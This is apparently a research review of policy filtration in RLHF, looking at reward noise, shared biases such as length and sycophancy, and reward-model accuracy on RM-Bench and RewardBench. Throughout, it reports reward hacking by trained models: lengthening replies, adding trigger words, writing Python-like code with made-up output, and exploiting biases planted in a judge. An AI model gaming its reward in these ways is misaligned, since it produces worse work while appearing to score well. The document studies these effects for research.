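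Raters may disagree because two responses are about equally good and they hesitate between them, or because each rater has a clear, strong preference but they don't all prefer the same response. Zhang and colleagues' argument about difficulty fits the first kind of disagreement better, since only hesitation makes a response hard to judge in the sense the argument relies on.

A reward model can be much less confident on pairs that raters call a tie than on pairs they disagree about. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on the majority labels from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair. They then averaged the probability that the model gave to the response it scored higher. This average was 0.786 on pairs where no rater opposed the majority's choice. It fell to 0.663 on pairs that most raters called a tie, as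 the argument predicts, but was 0.798 on pairs where raters disagreed and at least one had a strong preference. In a second dataset, HelpSteer2, the average was only slightly lower for divided pairs (0.722) than for agreed ones (0.751).

A reward-based filter would therefore drop many ties but keep many of the pairs people disagree on. Such pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute most of these disagreements to differences in taste or in how raters read the prompt, rather than to mistakes. Raters most often disagreed about how much detail a response should give.

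## The case that filtering selects the biases of preference rewards

The calculation in favour of filtering assumed that the reward model's errors on different responses are unrelated, but with preference rewards they are often related. Bai and colleagues' early models constantly recommended therapy, which suggests that their reward overrated such replies on many prompts. If the therapist reply about the sister ranks first among the five for that reason, a best-random filter gives it extra weight, and does the same on every similar prompt.

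Length is the best-known example of such a feature. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites findings, from the first uses of RLHF on language models to the present, that rewards rise with length regardless of content. It also cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight preference for length in the data, and that people systematically reward sycophancy, or agreeing with the user. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that checking whether raters agree with each other doesn't remove a bias they share. The objection to filtering is that responses with extreme scores tend to have extreme amounts of these features.

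### Replacing random error with a shared feature

The earlier model can be adapted to test this. Let q be a response's true quality and L the amount of some irrelevant feature, such as length. Both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they are independent of each other. The reward is now

r = ρ × q + √(1 − ρ²) × L

The reward still correlates with quality at ρ, so filtering orders as many pairs correctly as before. But when ρ = 0.7, the response with more L also gets the higher reward in about 75% of random pairs and 92% of best-worst pairs.

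By the formula, a response with reward r has an expected quality of ρ × r and an expected L of √(1 − ρ²) × r. The best and worst of five responses differ by an average of 2.33 standard deviations in reward, so with ρ = 0.7 they differ by an average of 0.7 × 2.33 = 1.63 in quality and 0.714 × 2.33 = 1.66 in L.

| Pair, ordered by reward | Quality gap (ρ = 0.7) | L gap (ρ = 0.7) | Quality gap (ρ = 0.4) | L gap (ρ = 0.4) |
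|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 1.03 |
| Best of five and a random other | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.58 | 1.33 |
| Best and worst of five | 1.63 | 1.66 | 0.93 | 2.13 |

Selecting the samples with the highest and lowest rewards roughly doubles both the gap in quality and the gap in L, so their ratio doesn't change. The ratio depends only on the reward model. With ρ = 0.4, the gap in L is 2.3 times the gap in quality.

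Random error also affects which responses rank first, since luck usually accounts for part of a top-ranked response's score. Over many prompts, luck largely cancels out but the bias towards length remains. Filtering therefore reduces random error, which more training data would have averaged out anyway, but not shared bias.

This is weaker than the claim that filtering favours bias over quality. In the model, filtering makes replies improve faster and lengthen faster. Quality never falls, because L is harmless by assumption. Real replies eventually get worse as they get longer, and a filter would bring the policy to that point sooner. The ratio could also worsen if bias matters more at the highest scores than the straight-line formula allows.

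*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a related result for best-of-N without assuming normal distributions. If a fraction U of all responses to a prompt score lower than a given response, keeping the best of N makes that response N × U^(N − 1) times as common. With N = 5, a response at the median becomes about 0.3 times as common, and one at the 95th percentile about four times as common. Selection therefore amplifies any behaviour that is over-represented among the highest-scoring responses. On benchmark datasets, sycophancy met this condition on a substantial fraction of prompts, but not all. A bias that reverses between prompts would partly cancel out, like random error.

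### A dialogue reward that favoured length

*VRPO* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) reports how a biased preference reward affected an assistant trained to answer phone calls on a user's behalf. The reward model learned from 36,000 labelled samples, and the assistant trained on 80,000 further conversations. Both started from the language model Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o then talked to the assistant and scored it on whether it completed the task, covered the details of the request and spoke fluently and appropriately.

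Their own method, VRPO, keeps PPO's reward but changes the value function that predicts it. An information bottleneck makes the value function discard details irrelevant to its prediction. Extra training losses, based on a frozen language model's predictions of each word, are meant to focus it on the words that carry meaning. In another run, the researchers applied their method to the reward model instead and trained the policy with ordinary PPO. The table gives the average of the three scores, in per cent.

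| Training step | GRPO | PPO | PPO with improved reward model | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 85.87 | 85.87 | 85.87 | 85.87 |
| 50 | 83.63 | 88.17 | 85.47 | 88.13 |
| 100 | 48.10 | 81.40 | 81.00 | 88.07 |
| 150 | 39.10 | 52.40 | 55.53 | 85.33 |
| 200 | 36.27 | 48.07 | 49.77 | 83.77 |
| Last | 36.17 | 40.13 | 47.67 | 83.80 |

The assistant's replies grew much longer during training under PPO and GRPO, but their length barely changed under VRPO. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the PPO and GRPO policies collapsed largely because they exploited the reward's bias toward longer replies. The timing is consistent with this, but no run held length fixed, so the policies may have exploited other features too.

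Some of the paper's claims are stronger than its figures support. According to the text, VRPO raised the average from 85.87% to 88.13%, but that was at step 50. VRPO finished two points below its starting score, and its task completion rate fell from 72.1% to 68.9%. The text also ranks VRPO above every baseline at step 50, but PPO was ahead by 0.04 points. The 75.90% reported as an "average performance improvement" is VRPO's task completion rate at step 100. The reported "final average performance exceeding 36.13%" matches the gap between VRPO and PPO with the improved reward model. VRPO prevented the collapse, but no method had improved the assistant by the end of training.

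Errors in GPT-4o's scoring are unlikely to explain a fall as large as the one from 86% to 40%. On 1,110 samples, four professional annotators rated conversation quality 4.526 out of 5 on average, and GPT-4o rated it 4.505. These similar averages don't prove that GPT-4o and the annotators agreed on individual dialogues.

The experiment shows that a learned dialogue reward can ruin a policy within 150 steps, even after 50 steps of improvement. It didn't include a rank filter, but the calculation above suggests that best-worst filtering would have made both the improvement and the collapse happen sooner. That prediction is uncertain because VRPO used the same reward as PPO and avoided the collapse by changing only the value function. The outcome therefore depends on how training turns rewards into updates as well as on the bias in the rewards.

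### Corrupted rewards on tasks with known answers

Measuring reward errors on a preference-based task requires people's ratings, so most controlled experiments corrupt the rewards on maths or code instead. Their conclusions seem to conflict, partly because the researchers generated the noise differently. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than how often they occur.

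*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) corrupted unit-test results at random, with new noise each time the model saw a problem. According to Gupta and Joshi, flipping every reward in up to 15% of the groups left the best validation reward within two points of the clean run's. Flipping 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points, probably because a single flip creates a false contrast in a group whose responses were equally good. The paper acknowledges that these controlled runs don't model persistent blind spots in a verifier (the program that checks answers).

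Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, independently flipped 25% of rewards on maths problems. GRPO averaged 32.2% over four benchmarks with the noisy rewards and 37.4% with clean ones. Their own method scored 35.9% with noise and 39.5% without. But they stopped the noisy runs after 200 steps and let the clean ones finish, so some of the drop in scores may come from shorter training.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced correct answers in the key with model-generated wrong ones, so training rewarded the same wrong answer to a question throughout. Accuracy on maths fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was corrupted and by 9.8 points when all of it was. They found no safe level of noise. They argue that earlier work overestimated robustness to noise, because at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in one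 widely cited dataset were correct.

Zhu and Kang then tested five algorithms that might have handled the errors better. With half the answer key corrupted, all five finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean data. One of the five was DAPO, which discards groups whose responses all receive the same reward. This filter doesn't remove a consistent error, because when some responses match the wrong answer and others don't, their rewards differ and DAPO keeps the group.

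Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, also rewarded a consistent wrong answer, the wrong answer a model gave most often in 96 attempts. But Qwen models kept most of their gains on maths and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted. Llama models on the same subjects, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, deteriorated at 50%. The type of noise therefore can't fully explain the disagreement with Zhu and Kang. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as robust. Rahman and colleagues looked for results that stayed close to the clean run, so they might well have counted a loss of 1.5 points as robust.

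The model's existing ability also matters. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two models with random rewards. Qwen2.5-7B's score on the maths benchmark MATH500 still rose from 40.8% to 57.5%, though correct rewards raised it to 71.0%. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 32.5% to 26.8%, while correct rewards raised it to 38.6%. Wu and colleagues conclude that misleading rewards help only on tasks a model can already do well. A model that improves despite noisy rewards may therefore be using skills it already had, so its improvement is weak evidence that the noise is harmless.

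Egashira, Vero and colleagues came closest to reproducing a shared bias in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and rewarded any response that contained a chosen word, whether or not the answer was right. By Gupta and Joshi's account, final accuracy was 85.6% with a clean reward, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". The model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word in front of its usual working, while the one rewarded for "python" wrote Python-like code and made up the output. Flipping rewards at random mostly just slowed learning.

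To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define a feature's conditional advantage as the average advantage that responses with the feature would have received under a correct reward. Accuracy collapsed when a trigger phrase was common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage. It usually plateaued when a common phrase had a positive conditional advantage, and rare phrases with a negative one faded away. The initial error rate predicted the results poorly. Accepting wrong answers on only one side of the correct value produced fewer errors at first than accepting them on both sides, but led to worse results.

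In the calculation above, L has a conditional advantage of zero because it is independent of quality. Length's conditional advantage could instead start positive, if fuller replies are often better, and turn negative as replies become bloated. This change would fit PPO's rise and fall in the dialogue experiment, although Zhu and colleagues didn't measure it.

These experiments resemble preference rewards only in part. A consistent wrong answer is specific to one problem, whereas a shared bias favours the same feature on every problem. The trigger words work across all problems, but each earns the full reward by itself, so once every response contains the word, all responses get the same reward and learning stops. A preference reward that adds a few points for length can still separate good and bad replies of the same length. Zhu and Kang list open-ended tasks as untested.

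Gupta and Joshi describe two results that are closer to preference training. In one study, researchers planted eight biases in a judge model, and the policies learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps. In the other, on reinforcement learning from preferences, the errors depended on features of what was being compared. In some settings, a leading noise-resistant method did badly, and a method that did not try to remove noise often did better. This supports the concern that a technique designed for random error can fail when the error is systematic, but neither result involved filtering by rank.

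### Can a KL penalty or a corrected reward contain the bias?

In the same model, strengthening RLHF's KL penalty on drift from the starting policy, which supporters of filtering may cite as a safeguard, reduces the bias and the improvement in equal proportion. The policy with the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the total is 1. This raises average quality by ρ/β and average L by √(1 − ρ²)/β. With ρ = 0.7, the increases are 0.70 and 0.71 when β = 1, and half as large under the stronger penalty of β = 2. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* similarly concludes, more generally, that training with a KL penalty amplifies much the same behaviours as best-of-N.

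A penalty can still help if it is strong enough to stop the policy before longer replies become worse. Bai and colleagues' penalty was nearly negligible, and Kang and colleagues switched it off for GRPO, which they describe as common practice on verifiable tasks. Zhu and colleagues report no penalty on their policy, so their experiment doesn't show whether one would have prevented the collapse. A strong penalty can also make random errors more harmful. Gupta and Joshi note that these errors otherwise mostly delay learning, but they lower the final accuracy when there is a KL penalty, because the weakened reward can't move the policy as far from its starting point.

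Correcting the reward model is more promising in principle, because it changes the ratio of quality to bias. Suppose ρ = 0.7 and the reward model's error comes equally from length and a confident tone. The best and worst of five responses then differ by 1.63 in quality and by 1.17 in each feature. Removing only the effect of length raises the quality gap to 1.89 and the confidence gap to 1.36. Training then pushes the policy harder towards confidence, but it also improves quality more and no longer pushes the policy towards length.

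In practice, correcting a reward for length can also remove information about quality, because the two are related. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites tests of two methods that weakened the link between reward and length. Both lowered overall accuracy on preference pairs and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response. According to the paper's analysis, sycophancy and expressed confidence are the features most likely to replace length as a bias. In the dialogue experiment, the improved reward model raised PPO's final score from 40.13% to 47.67%, still 38 points below its starting score.

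Developers could also check the reward against a more reliable judge during training. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty verifier with a correct one. Using the correct verifier at every tenth step meant that training that would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the trigger word and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. On a preference-based task, the more reliable judge would probably have to be a panel of people rating new responses throughout training.

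## The case that filtering helps by adding contrast, not by removing noise

The noise view and the bias view differ on what filtering does to errors in the reward. A third view is that these errors are largely irrelevant, because a policy learns by comparing responses, and keeping the best and worst increases the contrast even when every reward is correct. If so, the spread of the rewards should predict whether filtering helps, and the subject of the prompt should matter much less. Filtering could then work as well for advice as for code, if the reward model scores good replies far enough above bad ones.

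### Reward spread and learning speed

The theory behind this view comes from *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines reward variance as the variance of the rewards across the responses a policy might write to a prompt, which equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two random responses. Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, so a reward model that ranks the five replies about the sister correctly but spaces them 0.001 points apart has perfect accuracy and almost no variance.

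Razin and colleagues prove that policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, learn slowly when the reward model gives rewards with low variance. The minimum time needed to raise average quality by a fixed amount is proportional to variance^(−1/3), so dividing the variance by eight doubles that minimum. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore lead to slower learning than a much less accurate one. In their experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a substitute reward sometimes worked better than using the true reward because the substitute had more variance.

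The proof covers the variance across all responses the policy might write. A filter changes only which responses the policy trains on, not that variance, so the theorem makes the contrast view plausible but doesn't prove it.

### Selecting for maximum variance

Xu and colleagues cite this theory in support of max-variance down-sampling, which generates n responses to a prompt and trains on the m whose rewards have the greatest variance. Nearly 500 trillion different subsets of 16 responses can be chosen from 64. They prove that the best subset always consists of some number of the highest-reward responses and some number of the lowest, which leaves only 17 candidates.

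The proof works by swapping. Suppose that a chosen reward lies a distance d above the average of the chosen set, and an unchosen one lies a further δ above that. Replacing the first with the second changes the variance by

(2dδ + δ²)/m − δ²/m²

The first term is the rise in the average squared distance from the old average, and the second corrects for the shift in the average. The total is never negative, since m is at least 1. The same argument applies to rewards below the average. We can therefore keep swapping outwards, without lowering the variance, until the set contains only rewards from the two ends.

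Take eight responses with rewards of 1, 2, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8 and 9, which have a variance of 6.5, and keep four:

| Kept from the top | Kept from the bottom | Rewards kept | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1, 2, 4, 9 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1, 2, 8, 9 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1, 6, 8, 9 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 5, 6, 8, 9 | 2.5 |

The subset with the highest variance is the top two and the bottom two. Max-variance selection is therefore almost the same as the best-worst filter, but it is derived without any assumption about noise. With m = 2, the two rules pick the same pair. With larger subsets they can differ, because max-variance selection depends on the size of the rewards as well as their rank. If the rewards were 0, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 8, it would keep the top three and the bottom one.

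Xu and colleagues tested the rule with GRPO in six settings, covering school maths, competition maths and multiple-choice chemistry. In each one, the filtered version reached ordinary GRPO's best accuracy at least 1.7 times as fast. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of selection. In four settings, ordinary GRPO generated only 8 or 16 responses per prompt, while the filtered version generated 32 or 64. In the other two, both versions generated the same number, but the filtered one trained on a quarter of them, so each update took less compute.

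A separate, more informative test on school maths compared four ways of cutting each group to the same size. Max-variance selection beat choosing samples at random, with evenly spaced rewards, or with only the highest rewards. The rewards came from fixed rules that checked the answer and its format, so there was little noise to remove.

Zhou and colleagues, however, found that when the reward was accurate, training on best-random or best-worst subsets did slightly worse than training on all 16 responses. Both findings can be true, because a well-chosen subset can beat a random one and still do worse than the full group. So on verifiable tasks, choosing contrasting responses may mostly save computation.

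There is also some evidence from learned preference rewards, though only for images. *Expand and Prune* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same selection rule to an image generator, using as its reward PickScore, a model trained on people's choices between images. Training on the 12 of 24 images whose rewards together had the greatest variance produced higher PickScores than training on all 24. A faster version that drops images before they are finished ended at 23.72, compared with 23.32 for the full group.

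PickScore was also the training reward, so part of this gain could be reward hacking. Most of the other measures were also learned reward models. On GenEval, which checks properties such as the colours and positions of objects, a version that started from 48 images scored 0.726, compared with 0.719 for the unfiltered baseline.

Changing how the policy generates responses can also increase contrast. With right-or-wrong rewards, a group of eight responses contains 16 pairs of one right and one wrong answer if four are right, but only seven if one is right. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) aim for the even split. When most attempts at a task fail, they start new attempts partway through a successful one, and when most succeed, partway through a failed one. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, this raised a 14-billion-parameter model's best score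 from 27.4% to 29.5%, and the model reached the baseline's best score in about half the time. The method does not remove noisy rewards, so the improvement fits the contrast view better than the noise view.

### Why R² rises without better rewards

Zhang and colleagues chose their filters by R², taking a higher R² as a sign of more reliable rewards. But dropping samples with mid-range rewards raises R² even if the error is the same everywhere, just as the narrow range left by best-of-N lowers it.

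Suppose that rewards take the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with two responses at each value. One response has an actual score one point above its reward, and the other has an actual score one point below. The best-fit line misses every response by one point. R² is 1 − 10/30 = 0.67 for all ten responses, 1 − 4/20 = 0.80 for the four at −2 and 2, and 1 − 6/10 = 0.40 for the six in the middle. The rewards are equally accurate in each group, but R² differs because it measures error relative to the spread of the actual scores.

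Statisticians know this as a property of extreme-groups designs. In *How to Enhance the Power to Detect Brain–Behavior Correlations With Limited Resources*, de Haas (2018) simulated studies that test many people and then scan only those with the highest and lowest results. Scanning 30 people chosen this way from 180 detected a correlation of 0.3 about as often as scanning 100 chosen at random. It also inflated the estimated size of real correlations, while correlations of zero stayed at zero. A rise in R² therefore shows that the reward carries some information, but not that the extremes carry more of it. De Haas adds that extreme groups can hide a curved relationship. For a reward model, this could hide a point beyond which higher rewards go with worse responses.

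We can estimate how much of the reported rise comes from spread alone. If rewards are normally distributed and the error is constant, then

R² = V / (V + E)

where V is the variance that the line explains and E is the variance of the error. V grows in proportion to the variance of the rewards that the filter keeps. Starting from the unfiltered value of 0.886 and choosing among five responses gives:

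| Filter | Variance of rewards kept | R² expected from spread alone | R² reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.886 | 0.886 |
| Best-worst | 1.80 | 0.933 | 0.952 |
| Best-random | 1.11 | 0.896 | 0.922 |
| Best-of-N | 0.45 | 0.777 | 0.454 |

Spread alone predicts the right order of the four filters and explains about 70% of the rise for best-worst, but less than a third of the rise for best-random. The rest might come from more reliable extremes, or from the estimate's simplifications, since it treats all prompts as having the same average reward and ignores how responses are grouped. The estimate also explains much less than the full drop for best-of-N.

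### How mediocre responses can stall training

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer another reason why it might help to drop the middle. In the simplest version of their model, training pushes each response up or down with a strength of

probability × (reward − average reward)

A common response that is slightly better than average can therefore gain more than a rare excellent one. Suppose a policy writes an adequate reply 30% of the time (reward 0.8), an excellent one 1% of the time (reward 1) and a bad one otherwise (reward −1). The average reward is −0.44. The push towards each reply is its probability times the gap between its reward and the average. This is 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.372 for the adequate reply, about 26 times the 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the excellent one. As the adequate reply takes over, the average reward climbs towards 0.8 and the push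 on the policy soon shrinks to almost nothing.

Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. If the reward model wrongly gives the adequate reply a low score, the policy avoids getting stuck on it and reaches the excellent reply sooner. A wrong reward seldom matters if the policy rarely writes that response, or if the reward stays below the policy's average, since the response won't gain probability either way. Errors are harmful when they give bad responses high rewards, which encourages reward hacking, or middling rewards, which can stall training around a bad response.

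The proof assumes a single prompt, a simplified policy and exact gradients. The trap is also weaker when the adequate and excellent responses are similar, because learning one helps with the other. But Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect in a real language model. They asked it to satisfy two formatting constraints at once and gave half the reward for meeting only one. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one, while rewarding only full success could teach it both.

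They didn't study policy filtration, so applying their result to it is an inference. Best-worst filtering drops middling responses, which stops them from gaining probability but doesn't lower their probability as a low reward would. It also defines "middling" by rank within a small group. In the example above, 95% of groups of five contain no excellent reply, and in 79% the adequate reply ranks first. The filter would then give the adequate reply extra weight and might make the trap worse. The argument supports dropping the middle only once excellent responses are common enough to appear in most groups.

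Shang and colleagues also used their theory to define harm-aware accuracy, a new measure of reward models. Ordinary accuracy counts an error whenever the worse response gets the higher reward. Harm-aware accuracy counts an error only if the worse response's reward is also above the policy's average. If the average is 0.5, scoring the worse response 0.3 and the better one 0.2 no longer counts as an error, but scoring them 0.8 and 0.6 still does.

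To test it, they trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models on UltraFeedback, a set of general-purpose prompts, and used another reward model in place of human judgement. Harm-aware accuracy was usually better than ordinary accuracy at predicting which reward models would produce the most improvement. But its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Where a reward model makes errors does seem to matter for preference rewards, but this measure leaves most of the differences between reward models unexplained.

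Best-of-N filtering badly harms PPO by removing low-scoring responses, which also seems to conflict with the theory's claim that errors on those responses rarely matter. One possible explanation is that PPO needs the low-scoring responses but not their exact rewards. Changing a bad reply's reward from −1 to −0.8 hardly affects training, because the reply still scores below average and still loses probability. Removing the reply changes the average itself. When PPO sees only the top response to each prompt, its value function learns to predict top scores, so a good reply with a reward of 0.85 is penalised if the value function predicted 0.9. This explanation is also an inference, but it fits Xu and colleagues' finding that keeping only the highest rewards did worse than maximising variance, even with a rule-based reward.

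### When the spread is itself noise

A wide spread in rewards is useful only if it reflects differences in quality. On verifiable tasks it usually does, since some answers in the group are right and others are wrong. A learned reward model rarely produces ties, so its rewards vary somewhat even among equally good responses.

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained image generators with GRPO and learned rewards. The rewards kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark or oversaturated, depending on the reward model. Images made from the same prompt often had nearly identical scores. The researchers argue that GRPO turned the trivial gaps between these scores into large advantages by dividing by the group's standard deviation, a problem they call "illusory advantage". PPO doesn't divide by each group's standard deviation, so it is less exposed to this problem.

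Choosing the extremes doesn't separate real differences in quality from errors in the reward. If GRPO trains on only the top and bottom responses, their advantages are +1 and −1 whether the rewards were 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.52 and 0.48. If eight responses are equally good, the highest and lowest rewards are those with the largest errors in each direction. With normally distributed error, they differ by 2.85 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.13 for a random pair. Measured by contrast, this selection would look like a large improvement, even though the whole gap is error.

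Wang, Li and colleagues replaced the scores with win rates. A second model compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. This reduced reward hacking and raised the overall score on their own benchmark by 5.84%. They attribute the gains partly to the larger variance of win rates. But if the model ranks five images consistently, their win rates are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 however similar the images are, and GRPO turns these into the same advantages as any five evenly spaced scores. So the improvement more likely comes from better comparisons than from the extra variance.

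Added terms in the reward can create misleading spread on verifiable tasks too. DAPO's filter should discard groups whose answers are all wrong. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) examines a version of the filter that checks a combined score instead of correctness. If that score includes a length penalty, the wrong answers can get different scores, and the filter can keep the group.

A safer use of variance is to choose which prompts to train on. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) does this for tasks that have a good reference answer but no program to check responses, such as revising a scientific paragraph. The reward is the probability the model assigns to the words of the reference answer after writing out its reasoning. Most of those words are about equally likely whatever the reasoning, so the reward gives more weight to the few whose probability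 varies between attempts.

The filter uses the same variation. Before training, the model makes several attempts at each prompt. The researchers take the 10% of reference words whose probability varies most, average their standard deviations, and rank the prompts by the result. They keep roughly the top tenth, plus some hard cases. The table compares training with and without this filter:

| Task | Prompts kept | Measure | Without filter | With filter |
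|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph revision | 18% | Win rate against the untrained model | 61.6% | 63.7% |
| Medical questions | 16% | Win rate against the untrained model | 56.1% | 57.6% |
| Contract review | 200 of 330 | F1 score | 80.8 | 84.5 |
| Financial calculations | 12.5% | Accuracy | 67.1% | 68.4% |

The gains are modest but consistent, and they include tasks that no program can check. A method developed at about the same time, which averages the variation over all the reference words, worked less well on the two tasks where the researchers compared them, so the kind of variation matters as well as the amount.

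However, training could still go wrong when groups were filtered by variance alone. In some paragraph revision groups, none of the responses revised anything, yet their rewards still differed, and training on these groups eventually made the model stop revising. The researchers had to add a check that rejects groups whose answers miss basic requirements. With the reward otherwise unchanged, that check raised the win rate on paragraph revision from 57.8% to 61.6%, a larger gain than the variance filter produced when it was added afterwards.

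The filter also depends on the reference answer, which ties the variation to something a person has already judged to be good. There is no reference answer for the user who has fallen out with a sister. A variance filter for that prompt would have to use the reward model's own scores, and a wide spread could mean either that the replies differ in quality or that the scores are unreliable. Distinguishing between these requires a second measurement, such as how much several reward models disagree about the same reply.

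## Are rewards noisier for helpfulness and safety than for code and maths?

Preference rewards are often no noisier than rewards for code and maths when a learned reward model supplies the reward on every task, though doubts about filtering on them often assume otherwise. Reward models have usually been more accurate on clear-cut safety cases than on code or maths. On helpfulness, they match individual people's choices only moderately well, partly because people disagree with each other.

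### Accuracy by subject on RM-Bench

In October 2024, code and maths looked like the hardest subjects for reward models. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models on 1,327 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. For code and maths, they paired a right and a wrong answer from GPT-4o, checked against unit tests or the known solution. For chat, they planted factual errors in GPT-4o's answers. For safety, they used 284 harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and 157 that only sound harmful, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

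They then produced three versions of every response: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every version of the better response with every version of the worse one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three "hard" comparisons, the worse response is more detailed or more heavily formatted than the better one.

The reward model with the highest overall score, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, picked the better response in 95.7% of comparisons on safety, 69.5% on chat, 60.6% on maths and 54.5% on code. Guessing would score 50%. The 20 best models all did best on safety and worst on either code or maths. In the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer was better presented, the Skywork model's accuracy fell to 28.4% on maths and 30.7% on code, so it preferred the wrong answer about seven times in ten. This shared bias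 was strong on maths and code, whose answers a program can check.

In a chat example from Liu and colleagues, a reward model scored a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat at 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement", which makes the explanation wrong, lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong explanation scored 4.66.

### How the choice of pairs affects the result

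The gap between subjects partly reflects how Liu and colleagues built the pairs. Each safety pair consists of a refusal and a full answer, which are easy to tell apart. The reward model still has to take the request into account, since preferring every refusal would be right for only 284 of the 441 safety prompts (64%), but it never has to compare two reasonable replies. A maths pair consists of two attempts by the same model, which may differ in only one step. Another reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, scores correctness separately from verbosity, and its correctness scores clearly separated good responses from bad ones only on safety.

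Every pair also has an agreed right answer, even in chat. The researchers took a set of everyday prompts and removed 286 that weren't about facts, such as "How are you feeling today?" The same rule would have excluded the prompt about the sister. The chat score therefore measures how well a reward model detects factual errors, not how well it predicts which of two correct replies people would prefer.

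The order of subjects is different on RewardBench, an older benchmark. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (apparently a slightly later version) at 96.7% on reasoning, which covers code and maths, 94.7% on chat, 92.7% on safety and 88.4% on a harder set of chat prompts. Code and maths can therefore be the best or worst subjects for nearly the same reward model, depending on which wrong answers it has to reject.

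*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by pairing each right response with three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. It has no code section. The table omits one of its six domains, which has a different scoring rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, acted as a judge.

| Domain | Source of the responses | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
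|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | Wrong ones answer an altered prompt | 96.2 | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Safety | Ordinary and specially prompted | 93.3 | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Factual accuracy | Ordinary and specially prompted | 69.9 | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Maths | Ordinary | 62.8 | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Precise instructions | Ordinary | 42.5 | 66.3 | 61.9 |

Malik and colleagues list 21 leading models, and all but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on safety than on maths. Both Skywork models did worst in the two domains where the wrong responses were ordinary mistakes by language models. One of these domains tests precise instructions that a program can check perfectly, such as answering without the letter u.

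The maths scores also understate how accurately reward models compare pairs of answers. If a reward model's three comparisons on a prompt were independent, it would need a pairwise accuracy of about 92% to score 77.6%. The safety scores, however, cover the easier cases, because Malik and colleagues kept that section conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do.

### Newer reward models

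Some newer reward models write a critique before choosing a response, which has helped most on maths. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists RM-Bench scores for two of them, RM-R1 and BR-RM. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained two more with the same method and data, one starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, and the other from a DeepSeek model already trained to reason. Neither has a full set of chat scores.

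| Reward model | Safety | Maths | Code | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 69.5 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B | 93.9 | 80.2 | 66.8 | 75.3 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | 92.7 | 94.1 | 77.0 | 76.4 |
| RM-OPD, from Qwen | 96.8 | 64.8 | 53.4 | – |
| RM-OPD, from DeepSeek | 92.0 | 91.3 | 60.6 | – |

The two models that Su and colleagues trained differ by 27 points on maths, so the starting model matters a great deal. On RewardBench 2, the two models even differed in which subject they scored higher on. The Qwen version scored 84.0% on safety and 54.1% on maths, while the DeepSeek version scored 70.2% on safety and 79.2% on maths. Safety can also be hard for a small model. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) lists Rubric-RM-4B, which judges responses against criteria it writes itself, at 56.6% on maths and 34.3% on safety.

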